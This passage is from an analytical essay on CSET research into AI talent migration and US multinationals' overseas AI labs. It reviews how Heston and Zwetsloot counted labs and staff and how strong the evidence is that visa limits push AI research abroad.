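Most of the report's traceable citations come from CSET itself. Two CSET publications carried out parts of the research agenda that Arnold and colleagues had set. *Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent* looks at other countries' policies, and *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* is based on a survey of people with AI PhDs. Respondents who had left the United States reported a high probability of moving countries again, so their departure may not be permanent.

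Outside CSET, the blog Immigration Impact summarised the report. None of this shows that the report influenced a law or regulation, but CSET was trying to reach policymakers. According to one of the report's endnotes, the centre had already given an earlier version of the workforce paper, dated March 2019, to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president.

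## The 2020 study of where US companies do AI research

Heston's third CSET paper, *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity*, studies companies rather than workers. Heston and Zwetsloot listed the AI labs of large American technology companies, estimated where the companies' AI staff worked, and asked why companies do research and development (R&D) abroad. They found that most of the staff worked in the United States, although most of the labs were in other countries.

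### The security dispute

American multinationals once did nearly all their R&D at home. In 2019, Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen reported in *The Rise of Global Innovation by US Multinationals Poses Risks and Opportunities* that these companies' overseas R&D had grown nearly fourfold since the late 1990s.

Some economists think the United States benefits when its companies expand abroad, because they can draw on talent and ideas from around the world and may also export more and do more hiring and research at home. Others worry about security, because labs abroad train local engineers and joint projects can pass knowledge to local partners. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy warned that rival states would get access to many new technologies because those technologies would come from the commercial sector.

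The dispute is sharpest over China. In 2019, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Google's work there was "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military", a claim Google's chief executive disputed. One industry expert thought that China's AI sector would have developed much later if Microsoft had not founded its Asian research lab. A Microsoft Research representative told Heston and Zwetsloot that China would have reached the same point anyway. Both claims about the lab are hard to test, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in its representative's version.

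The paper does not settle this dispute. Heston and Zwetsloot wanted to give policymakers basic facts about where the companies worked, what they did there and why. They left later researchers to study how well companies control access to their foreign labs' work and how they divide ownership of it with local partners. Those questions matter more to the security argument than the number of labs.

### How the authors counted labs and staff

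The study covers Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Heston and Zwetsloot chose them because they scored highly on measures such as R&D spending, patents and purchases of AI startups.

To find labs, the authors searched company websites and news reports, then checked their lists with company representatives. A lab could be a separate AI group or an AI team within a larger research organisation. The authors accepted each company's own use of the words "lab" and "AI". They found no public AI labs at Amazon, which had begun moving its AI researchers into product teams in 2014, or at Apple, which does not discuss its AI research publicly. The list therefore covers only four of the six companies, as of October 2019.

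The authors used LinkedIn data from May 2020 to study staff at all six companies. They counted employees as AI staff if their profiles listed at least one of 46 skills. The list came from Burning Glass, a labour market analytics company, and included deep learning, computer vision and PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. It also included data science, chatbots and Google Cloud Platform, which many people use without doing any AI research.

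The authors chose a broad list to avoid missing people. They did not publish a total, but they said 500 staff were slightly more than 0.5 percent of the companies' combined workforce. If they meant the AI workforce, as seems likely, the total was a little under 100,000. Many of these people were probably engineers who used AI tools rather than researchers.

The authors also sorted each lab's work into three types:

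- basic research, which seeks fundamental advances in AI
- applied research, which uses AI research on known problems
- experimental development, which produces prototypes and products

They based these decisions on press releases, news coverage and other company statements, and a lab could belong to more than one type. For example, they put Google's lab in Bangalore in all three because its launch announcement promised fundamental research, work on problems such as healthcare, and improvements to apps. They did not visit labs or interview staff, so the classifications reflect what companies said their labs would do, which may differ from what the staff later did.

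CSET released the lab data on GitHub with links to the sources behind each decision, so other researchers can check or extend it. It did not release the LinkedIn data with it, which makes the staff figures harder to check. CSET also replaced the paper's original PDF with an updated version, but did not explain in its notice to readers what changed.

### Labs abroad, staff at home

The four companies had 62 AI labs in 17 countries. Twenty were in the United States, including six in Silicon Valley, four in or near New York and four in or near Seattle. European countries, mainly the United Kingdom and France, had 19 percent of the total, Israel and China had 10 percent each, and India had 8 percent. None were in Latin America.

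The main text lists four labs in Africa, one each in Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, but an endnote describes two Google labs in Accra, Ghana. This small discrepancy shows that the total depends on what counts as a separate lab.

The staff were much more concentrated. About 68 percent worked in the United States, and 46 percent in two metropolitan areas, San Francisco and Seattle. Including employees of subsidiaries such as Amazon Web Services lowered the US share only slightly, to 64 percent.

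| | AI labs | AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | The same four, plus Amazon and Apple |
| Date | October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Share in the United States | 32 percent | 68 percent |
| Google's share | 37 percent | 23 percent |

Google had 23 of the 62 labs, or 37 percent, but only 23 percent of the AI staff, partly because it gave separate names to teams in the same city. In Montreal, it had three labs on the list, Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind, which another company might have called one lab.

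Some of the gap also arises because the two counts cover different companies. Amazon had 19 percent of the staff but no labs on the list. Without Amazon, Google's share of the staff rises to about 28 percent, and it would rise further without Apple. The American share of staff can't be adjusted in the same way, because LinkedIn did not provide separate location figures for each company. The seven months between the two counts probably matter less.

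Counting labs also ignores their size. A ten-person Facebook team in Tel Aviv counts as one lab, and so does DeepMind's headquarters, which has hundreds of staff. Labs can also grow quickly. Facebook's Paris lab opened with six researchers and later grew more than tenfold. Staff numbers give a better idea of how much work a company does in each place, though the number of labs does show how widely it has spread its research.

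The staff count has its own bias because it relies on LinkedIn, which about 44 percent of Americans used, compared with 3 percent of people in China. Heston and Zwetsloot expected a much smaller gap among employees of American multinationals, but could not measure it. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all had AI labs but appeared to have fewer than 500 AI staff each. If the companies' Chinese employees were less likely to have profiles, the real American share was below 68 percent. Even so, LinkedIn showed 32 percent of AI staff abroad, so the true number abroad would have to be more than twice as high to erase the American majority.

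### What the labs did

Of the 62 labs, 41 did some basic research, and more than half did two or more types of work. About 85 percent of labs in North America and Europe did some basic research, and fewer than 15 percent focused on development. In other places, including India and Israel, most labs concentrated on applied research or development. Google's AI centre in China was an exception, at least when it opened, because Google said it would focus on basic research.

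The type of work also varied by company. Facebook's labs did almost only basic research, while Google's did both basic and applied research. Microsoft's were more likely to focus on development, and IBM's did all three. IBM and Microsoft also had a larger share of their labs outside North America and Europe, so some of the regional pattern may reflect where each company put its labs rather than a general decision to keep basic research in the West.

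### Why companies went abroad

Companies nearly always gave local talent as a main reason for choosing a location. The head of Microsoft's Asian lab said the company could not hire enough researchers in the United States, and that not all the best people would want to move there. Google reportedly hired half of its engineers in Israel from Tel Aviv University. Some labs, such as Google's in Ghana, recruited from a wider region. Labs in the European Union could hire citizens of any member state without a visa.

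Universities were important but did not explain every choice of location. Only 38 percent of the regions with at least one AI lab had one of the world's top 50 AI universities.

Access to markets was a weaker reason. Some governments require foreign companies to set up local facilities before they can sell there, and being close to customers helps companies adapt their products. Heston and Zwetsloot found little sign that market access led companies to open new AI labs, though it may have done so indirectly. In China, most of the few foreign R&D centres that did basic research had started with product development.

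The influence of cost is harder to judge because companies rarely admit to it. In a 2013 US government survey, American information and communications companies spent nearly twice as much per R&D employee at home as abroad. Host governments also offered tax breaks, cheap offices and subsidised electricity. Analysts cited in the paper thought low costs helped but were not enough without good local staff.

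The authors concluded that talent was the dominant reason. Most of their evidence came from the companies, and talent sounds better to a host country than lower wages as a reason for coming. The two reasons also overlap, since a company can want skilled people and prefer to pay them less.

### Did visa limits push labs overseas?

In the 2019 workforce report, Zwetsloot and colleagues, including Heston, wrote that visa problems had recently "led" Facebook, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Intel to set up AI centres in other countries. Their endnote for this claim contains only a remark by Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, that the company was "going where the talent is", and a note that Facebook had opened labs in Paris and Montreal. Schroepfer did not mention visas, and his remark comes from a newspaper article about new Facebook labs in Seattle and Pittsburgh.

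Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in 2017 that Canada's immigration system was better organised than the American one, but that this "didn't factor into" the decision to open a lab in Montreal. His other statements are consistent with this. In his announcement of the lab, *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal*, LeCun (2017) praised the city's academic AI community, its startups and government support for AI research. He also told Vanian (2017) that Canada was training a rapidly growing number of AI specialists. The lab's first head, Joelle Pineau, was a professor at McGill University in Montreal and kept her post there.

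This explanation from one executive undercuts one of the 2019 report's few examples, but it does not rule out immigration as a factor at other companies, or even for some of the people Facebook later hired in Montreal. To their credit, Heston and Zwetsloot quoted LeCun's statement in the 2020 paper even though it weakened a claim they had both helped to make.

Some of the new evidence in the 2020 paper is also weak. The authors quoted a July 2020 VentureBeat article as evidence that immigration obstacles had led companies to open AI centres abroad. That article lists the same five companies as the 2019 report, in the same order, followed by the same complaint about visas from the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow. VentureBeat almost certainly took the passage from CSET, so it was not an independent source. IBM's statement that 58 percent of the AI researchers in its American labs were foreign-born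 shows how much the company relied on immigration, but not that visa limits had led it to move any labs.

The most direct evidence was an email from a Microsoft Research representative, who said that some of the people the lab was hiring in China and India would normally have worked in the United States but could not get visas. A Toronto immigration lawyer similarly said that American technology companies were opening Canadian offices because they could attract and keep workers there. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source said how many people were involved, and both have a business interest in the subject.

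Economic research provides stronger support for the general idea. Heston and Zwetsloot cited several studies linking immigration restrictions to a shortage of software workers in the United States, and that shortage to more R&D abroad. One was an early version of Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), which examines how multinationals respond to limits on skilled visas. In slides published by Brookings (2019), Glennon concluded that the need for software talent had driven some of the growth in foreign R&D and influenced where it went, although the American parent companies remained the core of the system. These studies cover multinationals in many industries, so they do not show how many AI labs would have stayed in the United States under easier visa rules.

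The 2020 paper's conclusion is therefore more qualified than the 2019 claim. Heston and Zwetsloot thought that if American immigration policy were less restrictive, companies would probably open AI operations abroad at a lower rate, though they would still open some. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the paper's summary goes further and presents their own findings as a sign that restrictions push labs abroad. Their lab data could not show this because they had a list from a single date and could not find out when most of the labs had opened, so they could not compare openings before and after changes in visa policy.

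### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The $100,000 fee on H-1B workers hired from overseas is a new test of the link between visa limits and offices abroad, but it is inconclusive so far. Glennon told Fortune (2026) that multinationals can get around visa limits, for instance by building offices in Vancouver or Toronto partly to hire foreign talent. Startups have fewer options. Glennon's comments support the link, but they are an expert's judgment rather than a count of new offices.

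Employers have also found ways to keep hiring in the United States. Nine months after the fee took effect, some of the most valuable private startups were hiring more H-1B workers than before, according to *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026). Recruiters for large technology companies turned to foreign graduates who were exempt because they were already in the country, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump’s Other Tariff*, which strongly criticizes the fee. The proposed $103,265 fee would end that option for most companies.

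Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, And Employer Demand*, used an economic model to simulate the effect of H-1B visa fees. Demand for visas stayed strong in the model even if companies moved some H-1B jobs abroad, because H-1B workers earned less on average than comparable Americans, which let employers recover the fees.

Bramwell (2026) reported in *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs* that fees and delays were driving some staff at companies such as Google and IBM out of the United States. A multinational can sometimes keep these workers by moving them to a foreign office, which would shift staff abroad without a new lab opening.

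There seems to be no count of the companies' AI labs newer than the one from 2019. Broader figures suggest that R&D abroad is still changing. *Shifting Tides*, an analysis of US government data on multinationals, reports that services overtook manufacturing in the 2020s as the most dynamic sector for foreign R&D, and that American service companies seemed to prefer Asia. These figures cover all kinds of R&D, however, and AI may follow a different pattern.

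The 2019 list is now out of date. Pineau, for example, later oversaw all the labs of Facebook's fundamental AI research group and then announced that she would leave the company, now called Meta, in May 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*. CSET later published a dataset of companies' AI research, patents and hiring, three of the measures that Heston and Zwetsloot had recommended for future work. Its figures are by company, so it could not replace their map of individual labs.
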